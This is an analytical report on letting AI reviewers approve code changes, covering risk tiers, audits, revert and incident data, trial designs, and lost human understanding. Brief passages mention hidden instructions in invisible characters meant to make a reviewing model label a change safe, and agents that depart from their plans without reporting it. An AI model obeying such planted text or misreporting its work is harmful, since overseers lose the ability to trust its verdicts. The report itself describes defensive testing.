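The AI reviewer sorts everything in a change into known safe types, such as removing unused code, and known risky types, such as adding a security hole. It approves the change only if every part is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set time, and a person can stop them during that wait. Human authors can merge at once if their change passes, and a stricter check determines whether a colleague must read it afterwards.

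The daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes for each set of instructions, protects against repeated mistakes, which the cost rule misses because it treats each change separately. An agent that follows one bad instruction can make the same mistake in hundreds of places. Each change might be too small to justify a review, but together they could cause a serious failure.

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that Meta can run such a system on a very large scale, but not that automatic approval is safer than human review. RADAR was built to pick the safest changes, which would have failed less often under human review too. The reviewed changes also include some that RADAR passed on to people.

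According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and judged that no human reviewer had detected any of them. Even if that is right, their finding doesn't measure *d*, because faults that reviewers catch before the merge never become incidents.

The paper also reports a "330%" reduction in the median time to close a change, which is impossible if taken literally. Houck reads it as 3.3 times faster, or about 70 percent less time. Time in review fell by 35 percent. Adams and colleagues did not assign changes to RADAR at random, and they acknowledge that other differences could explain some of these results.

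*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial at Meta on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5 percent. Meta assigned some of these changes an extra, well-qualified reviewer. Engineers who wanted to merge without that reviewer's approval could add a plan for switching the change off or give a reason for going ahead. The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while review time grew by only 0.45 percent. This is good evidence that extra attention changes risky code, although a lower risk score does not necessarily mean fewer incidents.

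### Trying the gate before relying on it

Vercel and Rewind both began with a trial run in which the gate's verdict didn't count, as Anthropic recommends for Claude Approvals. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting its classifier this way, then showed engineers the labels and let them report mistakes, and only then allowed low-risk changes to merge without human review. Rewind ran its reviewer on more than 400 repositories for a week and required 90 percent agreement with people before going live. When people also reviewed a change that the AI had approved, they agreed with the approval about 99 percent of the time.

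Agreement is reassuring only if the people read the changes. Before Vercel introduced its gate, more than half of human approvals in the repository had no comments, and reviewers approved 18 percent of changes in under five minutes. Ona chose its low-risk conditions by studying changes that the human reviewer had approved without adding anything. Many of those changes were probably harmless, but this method can't separate them from changes that the reviewer approved without reading carefully.

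Teams should also decide in advance what would make them stop letting changes skip review. Vercel set limits on reverts, rollbacks and the team's mood. Its limit for reverts was 5.1 percent, three times the usual rate, which would have allowed 34 reverts among the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review. Vercel reverted none of them, but a limit that loose would detect only a large rise in reverts.

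### Why audits need to be large

Once changes merge automatically, a team no longer learns what a reviewer would have thought of them, so PagerDuty plans to have people review a random sample. A small sample can easily miss bad approvals. If 1 in 200 automatic approvals is bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 61 percent chance (0.995^100) of including no bad ones.

That figure assumes the auditor recognises every bad change. The last column of the table shows what happens if the auditor recognises only 40 percent of them.

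| Approvals in the sample | Chance of finding nothing, perfect auditor | Chance of finding nothing, 40% auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 82% |
| 300 | 22% | 55% |
| 600 | 5% | 30% |
| 1,500 | 0.05% | 5% |

Vercel's repository gets over 400 pull requests a week, and 58 percent merge without a human reviewer. A sample of 600 would equal about two and a half weeks of those merges and cost $24,000 to audit at $40 a review. A smaller team might need a year to accumulate that many. It can learn more from a small audit by sampling more heavily from the changes the classifier was least sure about, as long as it also includes some of the others.

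Planted faults give more information than random audits for the same effort, because the team knows that every one of them is bad. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain only half a bad change on average. The team can put 100 faults into copies of ordinary changes, send the copies through the gate and block any that pass just before the merge. If the gate stops 60, its true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The team can also plant faults in changes that people review, which would replace the guess for *d* with a measurement. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so they can't replace random audits.

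Vercel similarly tests its classifier against deliberate attacks. Before going live, each new version must resist three kinds of hidden instructions, including text in invisible characters that tells the model to label a change as safe. Vercel also never lets the classifier approve changes from untrusted authors.

Logs help when a fault still gets through. Rewind records the verdict, the findings and the cost for every change, and links each incident to the change behind it. If the AI approved that change for a bad reason, the team can search for others it approved for the same reason. Rewind's engineers can also request a human reviewer for any change with a single command. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from Intercom, reports that engineers there can do the same.

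### How the low-risk class grows

Teams usually begin with a narrow class of low-risk changes and widen it when nothing goes wrong. Meta raised one of its limits from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent. Adams and colleagues report that safety remained stable, but they give revert and incident rates only for all of RADAR's changes, not separately for those added by the higher limit.

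A team that looks only at combined figures can stop reviewing changes that still need it. Suppose 0.1 percent of the safest quarter of changes contain a serious fault, and 0.8 percent of the next quarter do. A fault costs $20,000, a reviewer catches 40 percent of faults, and a review costs $40. Reviewing a change prevents an average loss of $8 in the first group and $64 in the second, so the team should keep reviewing the second. But the average across both groups is $36, less than the cost of a review, so neither group appears to need one. A team that lets more changes skip review should therefore measure the newly exempted changes separately.

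A limit based on rank can also become looser without anyone changing it. If agents began to write riskier code and Meta recalculated the ranks, a limit set at the safest half would still let through half of all changes, even if those changes were riskier than before.

Stark reports that Ona's engineers now write smaller, more focused changes because large ones tend to need human review. This is mostly a benefit, but an author could split a risky 1,800-line change into two halves that each fall under the 1,000-line limit.

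The AI reviewer can become more lenient too. When Rewind's engineers find a type of warning annoying, they can have the reviewer stop giving it. North lists the build-up of these exceptions as one way the system could fail, because the reviewer might eventually ignore a whole class of real problems. Each exception therefore expires after 90 days unless someone justifies it again.

PagerDuty suggests applying the same idea to the whole low-risk class by occasionally returning a group of changes to full human review. This would show whether the group is still as safe as when the team exempted it, and give the team new human judgments to compare with the AI's. It would also keep some reviewers familiar with that code in case the team has to withdraw the exemption.

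## Do failures rise when fewer changes get human approval?

Several companies that cut back human approval have published their results, and none reports more failures. Anthropic's Claude Code team now reverts a smaller share of its changes, Intercom has less downtime, and Vercel reverted none of the low-risk changes that skipped review. A large, immediate rise in failures therefore seems unlikely when a company starts with its safest changes and can undo mistakes quickly. It is much harder to tell whether human reviewers would have prevented any failures, because the companies changed other things in the same months and a revert rate can fall even if the code is just as faulty.

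### From the author's machine to the stable release

The fullest account is Wang's October 2026 description of how the Claude Code team reviews code. Claude writes about 90 percent of that team's code. Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, took in about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September.

Most of the checking happens before a pull request exists. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter (a tool that flags suspicious or untidy code) on the author's machine, and a second agent that hasn't seen the first agent's conversation reads the diff. Once the pull request is open, CI tests it on several platforms, a group of agents looks for bugs and votes on the findings, and a separate review checks for security holes. A failed test or an open finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether the change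 needs approval from zero, one or two people.

Next, a merge queue repeats the checks on the latest shared code. Anthropic employees use the new version first, behind a feature flag. The team then releases it to users who have chosen "latest", and later to those on "stable". The author and the engineer on call watch for problems, and can switch off the flag, revert the change or release a fix.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who can be the author, so most changes would have no second human reader. To see how much human time the process takes, the team tracks the number of human comments, the time a pull request waits for a person, and the number of human approvals, each at the median and the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile matters because the median number of approvals could stay at one while a few changes each needed five people.

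The team tracks reverts and incidents as it reduces review time. If either rises, the team concludes that it has only moved human time from reviewing code to repairing it. Reducing review time without increasing reverts or incidents is a better target than shortening cycle time, which a team can do simply by checking less.

From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. The total number of reverts may still have risen, since doubling the merges and cutting the share by 40 percent would mean 20 percent more reverts. The share better indicates how safe each change is, but the total determines how often users encounter a fault and someone has to repair it.

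The process has also gone wrong. The team set its three-round limit because one overnight run went through more than 50 rounds of review. paddo, who has no such limit, also had a large change go through repeated reviews, each finding more bugs in how it handled refunds. Many were real, but some may have come from the previous round's fixes. A limit makes sense because a change that keeps producing new bugs may have a bad design, which another small fix won't correct. InfoQ reports that the team also acknowledges that its process still lacks a control.

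### Where Anthropic still requires a person

Changes to some of Claude Code's files always need a person's approval, which an agent's approval can't replace. These files include billing, the CI settings and the automatic updater, according to paddo. A team should consider the consequences of a fault as well as its likelihood, because a fault in the updater, for example, could prevent the company from sending users the fix.

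*How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* (August 2026), by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, describes a similar division across the whole company. Anthropic sorts its code by risk, reserves human review for regulated or critical code, and requires strict human approval for some entire codebases. Elsewhere, agents can approve changes, and people later check a sample weighted toward riskier changes. Before trusting a new AI reviewer, the security team tries to get malicious changes past it. Clinton also reports that a human reviewer once stopped a change that agents had started on their own.

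Clinton estimates that the automated checks would now catch about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This is a good reason to add AI review to human review but a weak reason to replace human review, because the estimate covers only bugs that got past the earlier checks. If human reviewers catch 60 of every 100 bugs, and AI reviewers would catch a third of the 40 that people miss, or about 13, then using both leaves about 27 bugs. To do as well as people without their help, the AI reviewers would also have to catch 47 of the 60 bugs that people catch, or 78 percent. We can't tell from past incidents whether they would, because the bugs that reviewers caught never caused incidents.

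The estimate may also be too high for future bugs if Anthropic had already tuned its reviewer on the claude.ai incidents, as the Claude Code team does with its own incidents.

### Less downtime at Intercom

Intercom, which makes customer service software, approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically. In the nine months after its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity, the company doubled its deployments. Downtime caused by breaking code changes fell by 35 percent over the same period, and Intercom concludes that shipping faster made it safer.

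Automatic approval can't explain most of that improvement directly. Suppose the company used to make 100 deployments with 100 minutes of downtime, and now makes 200 with 65 minutes. If 19 percent of those 200 were approved automatically and caused no downtime, the other 162 caused all 65 minutes. That is about 0.4 minutes each, down from 1 minute. So the changes that people still approved must cause at least about 60 percent less downtime on average than changes did before.

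Intercom's other practices could account for some of this. Its AI reviewer refuses large changes, so engineers have to split them. New code reaches production 12 minutes after the merge on average, and the engineer who shipped it has to watch it and be ready to roll it back. Downtime also depends on how long each failure lasts, so it can fall even when failures rise. For example, thirteen half-hour outages add up to 390 minutes, which is 35 percent less than the 600 minutes from ten one-hour outages.

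The company also reports that it reverts AI-written code far less often than human-written code. For the backend (the code that runs on its servers), the rates are 0.53 and 5.39 percent. But these rates are grouped by who wrote the code, so they don't show whether human approval affects failures. Agents were involved in 93 percent of pull requests, so people still approved about four fifths of the agents' work. The few changes that engineers write by hand may also be the hardest ones, which would raise their revert rate regardless of who approved them.

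Intercom tested automatic approval directly in a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert none of them. At a revert rate of 0.53 percent, 100 changes would produce no reverts 59 percent of the time, so the pilot could have ruled out only a large increase in the revert rate. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 changes were released without human review.

Intercom argues that human review never guaranteed safety, because people had approved every product change that caused an outage. Reviewers do miss serious faults. But if people have to approve every change, someone will have approved every harmful change that ships, whether reviewers catch 10 percent of faults or 90 percent.

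### Two small trials without a failure

Unlike the others, Vercel also published results for similar changes that people did review. It reverted two of these 513 low-risk changes (0.39 percent) and none of the 671 that skipped review. If review made no difference, both reverts would still fall in the reviewed group about 19 percent of the time by chance, so the result is no evidence that skipping review is safer. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6 percent, about 50 percent higher than the rate it observed with review.

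Engineers also chose which changes to have reviewed. If they asked for a review when they felt uneasy about a change, the reviewed changes were already riskier, and the two groups could have had similar revert rates because reviewers caught the extra faults. Seventy percent of these voluntary reviews produced no comments, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but reverts are so rare that a few useful comments could have prevented enough of them to make the rates similar.

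The comparison shows that revert rates depend heavily on which changes are counted. Vercel normally reverted 1.7 percent of all changes in this repository, more than four times the rate for the low-risk changes that people reviewed. A company that compared its automatic approvals with its overall average would therefore see a large apparent improvement even if skipping review did some harm.

Customer.io had no production incidents in its first 500 AI-approved changes, according to Bates, while the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. The true incident rate could still be as high as 0.8 percent, calculated by the method Vercel used. At that rate, if an incident costs $20,000, the average loss would be $160 per change, and a $40 review would be worthwhile if reviewers caught more than a quarter of the faults. The true rate is probably well below 0.8 percent, but 500 changes are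 too few to be sure.

Vercel's results also provide the best argument that less human approval could reduce failures. Reviewers went from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. They began reviewing large, high-risk changes after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and raised security concerns on 27.2 percent of high-risk changes, up from 6.3 percent. If many of those concerns were valid, the company gained more from reading risky changes carefully than it lost by not reading safe ones. Vercel doesn't report how many were valid, and the share of high-risk changes that people approved after barely looking at them stayed at about 12 percent.

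Rollbacks of live releases fell from 2.8 to 1.9 a week, and no automatically approved change caused one. The only rollback that involved an incident came from a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had marked it high-risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. The fall in rollbacks could be due to chance. If each period had lasted ten weeks, a difference this large would appear about one time in four with no real change in the rate.

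### A company that tightened its rules

At least one company, the employer of the junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's interviews, restored senior approval for AI-written code after outages. Such a rule delays changes. If the approver looks at the work about once a week, as Pipeline Mag reports of this case, a change finished at a random moment waits half a week on average, even with nothing ahead of it.

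The outages show that AI-written code can do enough damage for a company to accept that delay, but not that the new rule worked. Suppose a company averages four outages a quarter and adds such a rule after a quarter with eight. The next quarter will probably be better even if the rule does nothing, because the company acted after an unusually bad one.

Rules made in response to outages also distort comparisons between companies. If the companies with the most fragile software are the ones that restore senior approval, strict approval will correlate with more failures, even if it prevents some. Similarly, if companies with reliable software relax their rules first, the relaxed rules will seem to cause their low failure rates.

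The published cases are not a fair sample either. A company whose experiment ended in an outage has little reason to write about it, while some of those that report success sell related products. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reported the launch of Anthropic's new review product nearly six weeks after the Claude Code team published its results. The accounts also aren't fully independent, since Clinton cites Intercom's figures in support of Anthropic's approach, and Intercom uses Claude to write its code. The numbers may still be correct, but the failures that other companies didn't report might lead to a different conclusion.

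### How the revert rate can improve by itself

Suppose a team merges 100 changes and reverts two of them because of faults. If it had split every change in half, the same code would have produced 200 merges, and the same two faults would still have led to two reverts. The share of changes reverted would have fallen from 2% to 1% with no difference in the code.

This is close to the Claude Code team's result, though Wang's figures don't show that its changes became smaller. The concern is more serious at companies whose gates reward small changes, such as Intercom and Ona. Small changes are easier to understand and revert, but a team that wants to know whether its code has become safer should also count failures per unit of finished work or per hour of use.

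The revert rate also depends on how a team responds to faults. The Claude Code team may revert a bad change, switch off its flag or "fix forward" by merging a correction on top. Agents make corrections faster to write, so a team may come to prefer them. If it once reverted 75 percent of its faulty changes and now reverts 45 percent, its revert rate falls by 40 percent even if faults are just as common. Counting corrections and switched-off flags as well would solve this, but someone would then have to decide which later changes were corrections.

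A high revert rate isn't always bad either. A team that watches its releases closely will revert more changes, and sooner, than one that leaves users to report problems. Some reverts have nothing to do with faults, such as when a manager delays a feature. Engineers under pressure to keep reverts low may leave a doubtful change in place, which improves the figure but makes the product worse.

Incidents are closer to actual harm, but their number depends on what a company notices and chooses to record. One team may open an incident for every failed checkout, while another waits until hundreds of customers complain. A simple count also gives a slow page the same weight as a leak of customer data. Weighting incidents by cost helps, but the total then depends on a few rare disasters that a short trial will probably miss.

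Some faults take longer to appear than any of these companies waited. When the Claude Code team published its results on 15 October, its September changes were between two and six weeks old. That is long enough for someone to notice a broken button, but perhaps not a security hole or a slow loss of data.

Damage to the design is even harder to detect. A reader commented on Fin, an Intercom site, that agents copy whatever patterns the code already contains, so they could spread bad ones faster than any human team could. Intercom's chief technology officer, Darragh Curran, agreed that the company has to be deliberate about what good code looks like, both when agents write it and when they review it. That is sensible, but downtime and reverts would not show whether it works. At the company that He and colleagues studied, for example, the revert rate did not indicate a problem even while bug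 fixes grew faster than pull requests.

### Better models in the same months

The Claude Code team changed its review process while the models that wrote and reviewed its code were improving. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists Anthropic's releases over that period: Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in August. In a conversation published by Simon Willison, a member of the Claude Code team called Fable a "totally different step change improvement" and said it could build many features in one attempt.

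When a team adopts a better model and stops reviewing changes, failures can fall even though dropping review lets more faults through. Suppose 5 in every 100 changes used to contain a serious fault and reviewers caught 2 of them, so 3 reached users. The better model reduces the faulty changes to 2 in every 100, and without review both reach users. The failure rate has fallen by a third, but if reviewers had still been catching 40 percent of faults, an average of 1.2 would have reached users.

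A team could still be right to stop the reviews. Under the cost rule, a review that used to prevent 2 failures per 100 changes now prevents 0.8, which may no longer justify its cost. The falling failure rate supports stopping because it suggests that reviewers have less to catch. But it isn't evidence that they were catching nothing, and a team that believes this may also stop reviewing changes where a single missed fault would be very expensive.

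To separate the two causes with the team's own records, someone would need to compare changes that the same model wrote in the same weeks, some with human approval and some without. Even this is difficult because the classifier sends the riskier changes to people. In a simple comparison, changes with human approval would fail more often, which would make the reviewers look harmful.

### A trial that would settle it

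A company could measure the effect of human approval by randomly choosing which changes need it, once they have passed their tests and AI review. The two groups would then contain similar changes from the same models and weeks, so if their failure rates differed by more than chance would explain, human approval would be the cause. Meta's randomised trial of extra reviewers shows that a large company can run this kind of experiment.

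The company would have to count each change in the group the computer assigned it to, even if someone chose to review it. At Vercel, people voluntarily reviewed 43 percent of the low-risk changes. Moving such changes into the reviewed group would bring back the problem of engineers picking the doubtful ones. Keeping them in their assigned group would show what happens when review becomes optional.

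The main obstacle is the number of changes the trial needs. If the revert rate with human approval is 0.4 percent, the trial needs about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 0.8 percent at the usual significance level. Vercel's repository, with about 400 pull requests a week, would take almost seven months to supply both groups, even if every change qualified. Detecting a rise in the incident rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 changes in each group. Anthropic's main repository receives that many in two days, though only some would be suitable.

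The company should follow both groups for perhaps a year, rather than a few weeks, and record corrections, incidents and security reports as well as reverts. The engineers who trace each failure back to a change shouldn't know whether a person had approved it. The company should add up all the human time spent on each group, including repairs, and decide in advance how large an increase in failures it would accept in return for the time saved.

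Random assignment of individual changes would still miss two effects. If authors don't know whether a colleague will read their code, they may take the same care with every change, so the trial can't measure whether they become careless once nobody reads it. And when half the changes skip review, reviewers have more time for the other half, which makes human approval look better than it would with a full queue. To capture both effects, the company would have to assign whole teams at random, with some keeping human approval for every change and others dropping it for low-risk ones. That would take many teams, because teams differ much more than two random groups of changes do.

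Meta may be able to use its existing records to test whether human review prevents failures. Its system can approve some agents' changes automatically if they rank among the safest 50 percent. A change just inside that limit carries almost the same risk as one just outside, but only the first can merge without human approval. If many more of the changes just inside the limit later caused problems, that would be good evidence that reviewers had been preventing problems in the changes just outside. The result would apply only to changes near the limit, but those are the ones Meta would exempt next if it raised the limit again.

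## What is lost when nobody reads the code, and who answers for it?

Counting failures tests only one purpose of code review, which also spreads knowledge of the code and provides the safeguard of a second approval. Experiments from 2026 show that people understand code less well when AI has written it for them, but nobody has followed working teams long enough to see the consequences. Responsibility is easier to assign, because a team can name an owner for every change without asking a second person to read it. This works only if the owner has the time and knowledge to judge the change.

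### The argument for ending mandatory review

Monperrus makes the fullest case against mandatory human review, in a paper that draws on earlier research and has no new data. He claims that coding agents can do every job of review more cheaply than people. An agent looking for faults can read the whole file, the tests and each function's history, while a human reviewer mostly reads the diff. Agents can also enforce naming and other conventions. They can spread knowledge by writing explanations and updating the documentation at every merge, which Monperrus considers more reliable than remarks from a busy colleague.

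He also claims that a team can't keep having agents write code while people review all of it. Agents produce large amounts of plausible code with subtle errors that a person reading a diff is unlikely to see. Reviewers approve it because it looks right and passes its tests. The review queue also keeps growing, so the team gets neither the speed of agents nor the protection of review.

Finally, he claims that human review of routine changes is no longer worthwhile. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person only when the agents are unsure or the change is risky. People would still approve high-risk changes, new design choices, and regulated code for which a named human must be legally accountable. This proposal is much closer to the risk tiers that companies already use than the paper's title suggests.

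Engineered Intelligence's *The Greenfield Privilege* describes a talk by Ryan Lopopolo of OpenAI about a million-line project in which agents write and merge all the code, and people look at it only after it is merged, if at all.

### Can agents do every job of a review?

Much of the evidence Monperrus offers on finding faults is about writing code instead. He cites agents that solve more than 80 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects. Those tasks come with a description of the problem, whereas a reviewer has to find problems that nobody has noticed. He also cites studies of AI review comments, but there is no figure for how many faults the AI overlooks, and the same is true of the newer review tools.

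Monperrus answers several objections. He accepts that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to write, and recommends using different models and specialised security reviewers. He accepts that someone could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a change, and that nobody has fully solved this. Another objection is that only people can judge a program's overall design. He replies that design belongs in separate documents and meetings, since most review comments concern small things. He is partly right, but somebody still has to check that the code follows the design, and agents sometimes depart from their plans without reporting it.

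The claim about knowledge is the hardest to defend. An agent can write a clear explanation every time the online shop's delivery fee changes, but the team learns nothing unless somebody reads it. A reviewer who has to decide whether the change is right has a reason to read closely. Monperrus also lists the team's awareness of changes as a goal of review, but gives no separate argument that agents can provide it.

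He concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to replace it. These might teach better than review does, because a colleague can explain an idea fully instead of leaving a short comment. But they take people's time, so they reduce the savings from dropping review.

How much teaching a team would lose by ending review depends on the team. Engineered Intelligence argues that calls to end review come from vendors and from new projects "where nobody is teaching anybody anything". A vendor can be right about its own product, but the point about new projects is a good one. Five experts starting a new program have little to teach each other about it, while a new employee at a bank may face twenty years of code that only a few colleagues understand.

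### Is human review of agents' code bound to fail?

Monperrus cites a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents, to show that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code. Newer evidence supports his claim better, including the growth in silent approvals that He and colleagues found. Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which measures engineering teams' work. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. Osmani stresses that nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

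In the same data, incidents per pull request more than tripled. The companies that reported no such rise had first chosen which changes to exempt from review and added other checks. The Faros figures can't show whether missing reviews caused the incidents, since the code itself may have become worse. They do suggest that a team should decide which code to leave unread before it runs out of time to review everything.

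Monperrus's position also leaves it unclear why a team should rely on human review for its most dangerous changes if that review gives no real assurance. The best answer is that people review well when they have less to read, as Vercel's reviewers seemed to do. But then the problem is a shortage of time, which a team could also address by accepting fewer changes or training more reviewers.

### Do people understand code that AI wrote for them?

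Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, had 35 students, academics and professional developers solve one small programming task by hand, solve another with an AI chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four faults in each participant's two solutions and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them. Until then, the participants didn't know they would be tested on their understanding.

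| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found faults recognised from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |
| Marked lines that had no planted fault | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching, but the share of faults that people missed rose from 11.5 to 20 percent. In a real program, a missed fault can waste far more than ten minutes. More than half of those who rated their understanding gave both of their solutions the same score, so people don't always notice the difference.

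The participants in the last column were in a position like that of a colleague reviewing a change, and they missed a third of the faults. Oertel and colleagues planted the faults after the authors had finished, so an author could notice that a line had changed. Real faults are usually there from the start, and some come from the author's own misunderstanding, which a good memory of the code won't reveal. The researchers didn't test who is better at finding those, so their results don't show that authors should check their own code.

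The tasks were also tiny, and the participants looked for the faults in the same session, so the experiment is weak evidence of what people remember after a month. A chatbot also leaves more for the programmer to do than an agent does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent directly by having 54 computer science students build a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

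People who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but did much worse on questions about their own code. They had seen a diff and a summary for the agent's edits, which is roughly what a human reviewer sees. Those who accepted the edits file by file answered 78 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 62 percent for those who let edits through by typing the next instruction. Even the file-by-file group scored below the average for people who had used the chatbot. Only seven people accepted edits file by file, though, and they had done better on a test of programming knowledge beforehand, so the care they took may not explain their higher scores.

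The students then had to add features to their own game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent's users started with better code but understood it less, and that the two effects largely cancelled out. This is some support for letting agents write code that people will later maintain, as long as the code is good. It is less reassuring about review, because reviewers have to judge whether the code is good.

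### Do people who delegate learn less?

Understanding one program is different from being able to program. A reviewer who has forgotten how the billing code works can reread it, but rereading won't help them spot a kind of fault they never learned to recognise.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers, most with at least four years' experience, to do two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50 percent and the other half 67 percent. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, the gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to reviewing. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average.

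Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant, which Shen and Tamkin grouped into six patterns. In the three least engaged patterns, which included leaving all the coding to the AI, average scores were between 24 and 39 percent. In the other three, people asked about concepts or had the assistant explain its code, and average scores were between 65 and 86 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so curious people may simply have both asked more questions and learned more.

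Other trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning overall. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people later took a test without AI. Earlier access to an AI assistant raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people in total, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 34th. The decline was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

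Long-term evidence is rarer and shows only correlations. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Users who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to gain skill more slowly, except those on the rosters of two elite competitions. One explanation is that the best programmers use AI to practise more, while others use it to avoid practice. The evidence so far suggests that AI can teach people who want to learn, but people who want to finish quickly will learn less. Developers with a queue of changes and a target for merged pull requests will often want to finish quickly.

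### Does anyone need to know the whole program?

Programmers have begun to use "cognitive debt" for the gap between a system and what its team understands of it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes it as a property of the team. One developer's ignorance of the billing code does little harm if a colleague can explain it. The debt grows when nobody on the team can, and it is easy to overlook because the software keeps working.

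*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources on the subject, mostly articles by people who develop software. Some developers wrote that review had changed from a conversation between developers into a check on generated code. Others said they avoided parts of their systems that they no longer trusted, or expected an outage that once took ten minutes to fix to take hours. These accounts show what worries developers, but not how common the problem is, because people who have no trouble rarely write about it. Storey is a co-author, so the review doesn't independently confirm her idea.

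According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team takes the opposite view, that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code or needs one. Developers ask Claude to explain the part they are working on. In *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head*, the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026) replies that getting by without a complete picture most of the time is different from never needing one. The commentator also asks how the team would notice a wrong explanation when Claude both writes and explains the code, and cites a case in which Claude's neat answer about closing reported issues was wrong in a way that affected users.

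The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Storey agrees that software has never required one person to understand a whole system. Each important part does need someone who can tell a right explanation of it from a wrong one. A developer who doesn't know the code can still check an explanation by running a test or reading the lines it refers to. But checking takes time, which is scarce in an outage, and the table above suggests that people new to a piece of code also raise more false alarms.

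Asking for explanations may not be enough to build that ability. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, the six people who asked the agent to explain the project answered 64 percent of the questions correctly, no better than people who had pasted in the task instructions. Six people are too few to contradict Shen and Tamkin's more hopeful result, but their scores are a reason not to assume that an explanation leaves someone able to judge the code.

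A team could test this by taking past incidents and giving engineers Claude's explanation of the code involved, with some explanations replaced by plausible false ones. If engineers catch most of the false ones in reasonable time, the team probably understands enough. Tavantzis and colleagues found a simpler check in their sources, in which a team picks the files that change most every three months and sees whether two engineers can explain each one.

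Their sources also suggest ways to prevent the debt, such as rotating reviewers or having an agent quiz developers about their code and block the change until they can explain it. These ideas are plausible, but according to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

### Where the next reviewers come from

People who already knew the code did more than four fifths of the reviews in the Harvard data. They had learned it by writing it and by reading other people's changes. When agents write the code and AI reviewers read it, people have fewer chances to learn it, and the team has fewer people who can review the changes that still need human review.

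Suppose five people know the shop's billing code well enough to review it. Every year, 20 percent of them leave or lose touch with the code, and the rest teach it to as many new people through review, so the number stays at five. If the team reads half as many changes and so teaches half as many people, the group shrinks by 10 percent a year. After one year it has 4.5 people on average, which nobody would notice. After five years it has about three. If agents also rewrite the code so quickly that 30 percent leave or lose touch each year, fewer than two remain after five years.

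The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a trial lasting a few months would miss the problem. Each expert who leaves also makes the decline worse, because that expert was teaching others. Risk tiers can add to the problem, because new employees usually learn to review on small, safe changes, and these are the first ones a team stops reading. The team still needs experts to review the dangerous changes, but it has removed the practice that people needed to become experts. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org*, for example, still calls for specialists to review security-sensitive code, and those specialists need some way to learn.

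AI reviewers may improve faster than human knowledge declines, in which case the loss would matter little. Relying on this is reasonable for a shop's order history page but riskier for the billing code, because if AI reviewers don't improve fast enough, the team can restore the approval rule in a day but needs years to train the people who would apply it. An easy precaution is to have newcomers review some low-risk changes as training, after the merge so that nobody waits for them.

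### Can a machine be responsible?

In *The Final Bottleneck*, Armin Ronacher argues that people still limit how fast software can ship, even with faster agents, because machines can't carry responsibility. As long as he is accountable for what he ships, he has to understand it, no matter how much of the writing and reviewing agents do. He expects society to insist that somebody takes responsibility.

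An agent probably can't be fully accountable. It can explain why it made a change and can often repair the damage, but punishing it would achieve nothing, and it can't pay compensation, lose its job or go to court. A person or a company has to bear those consequences.

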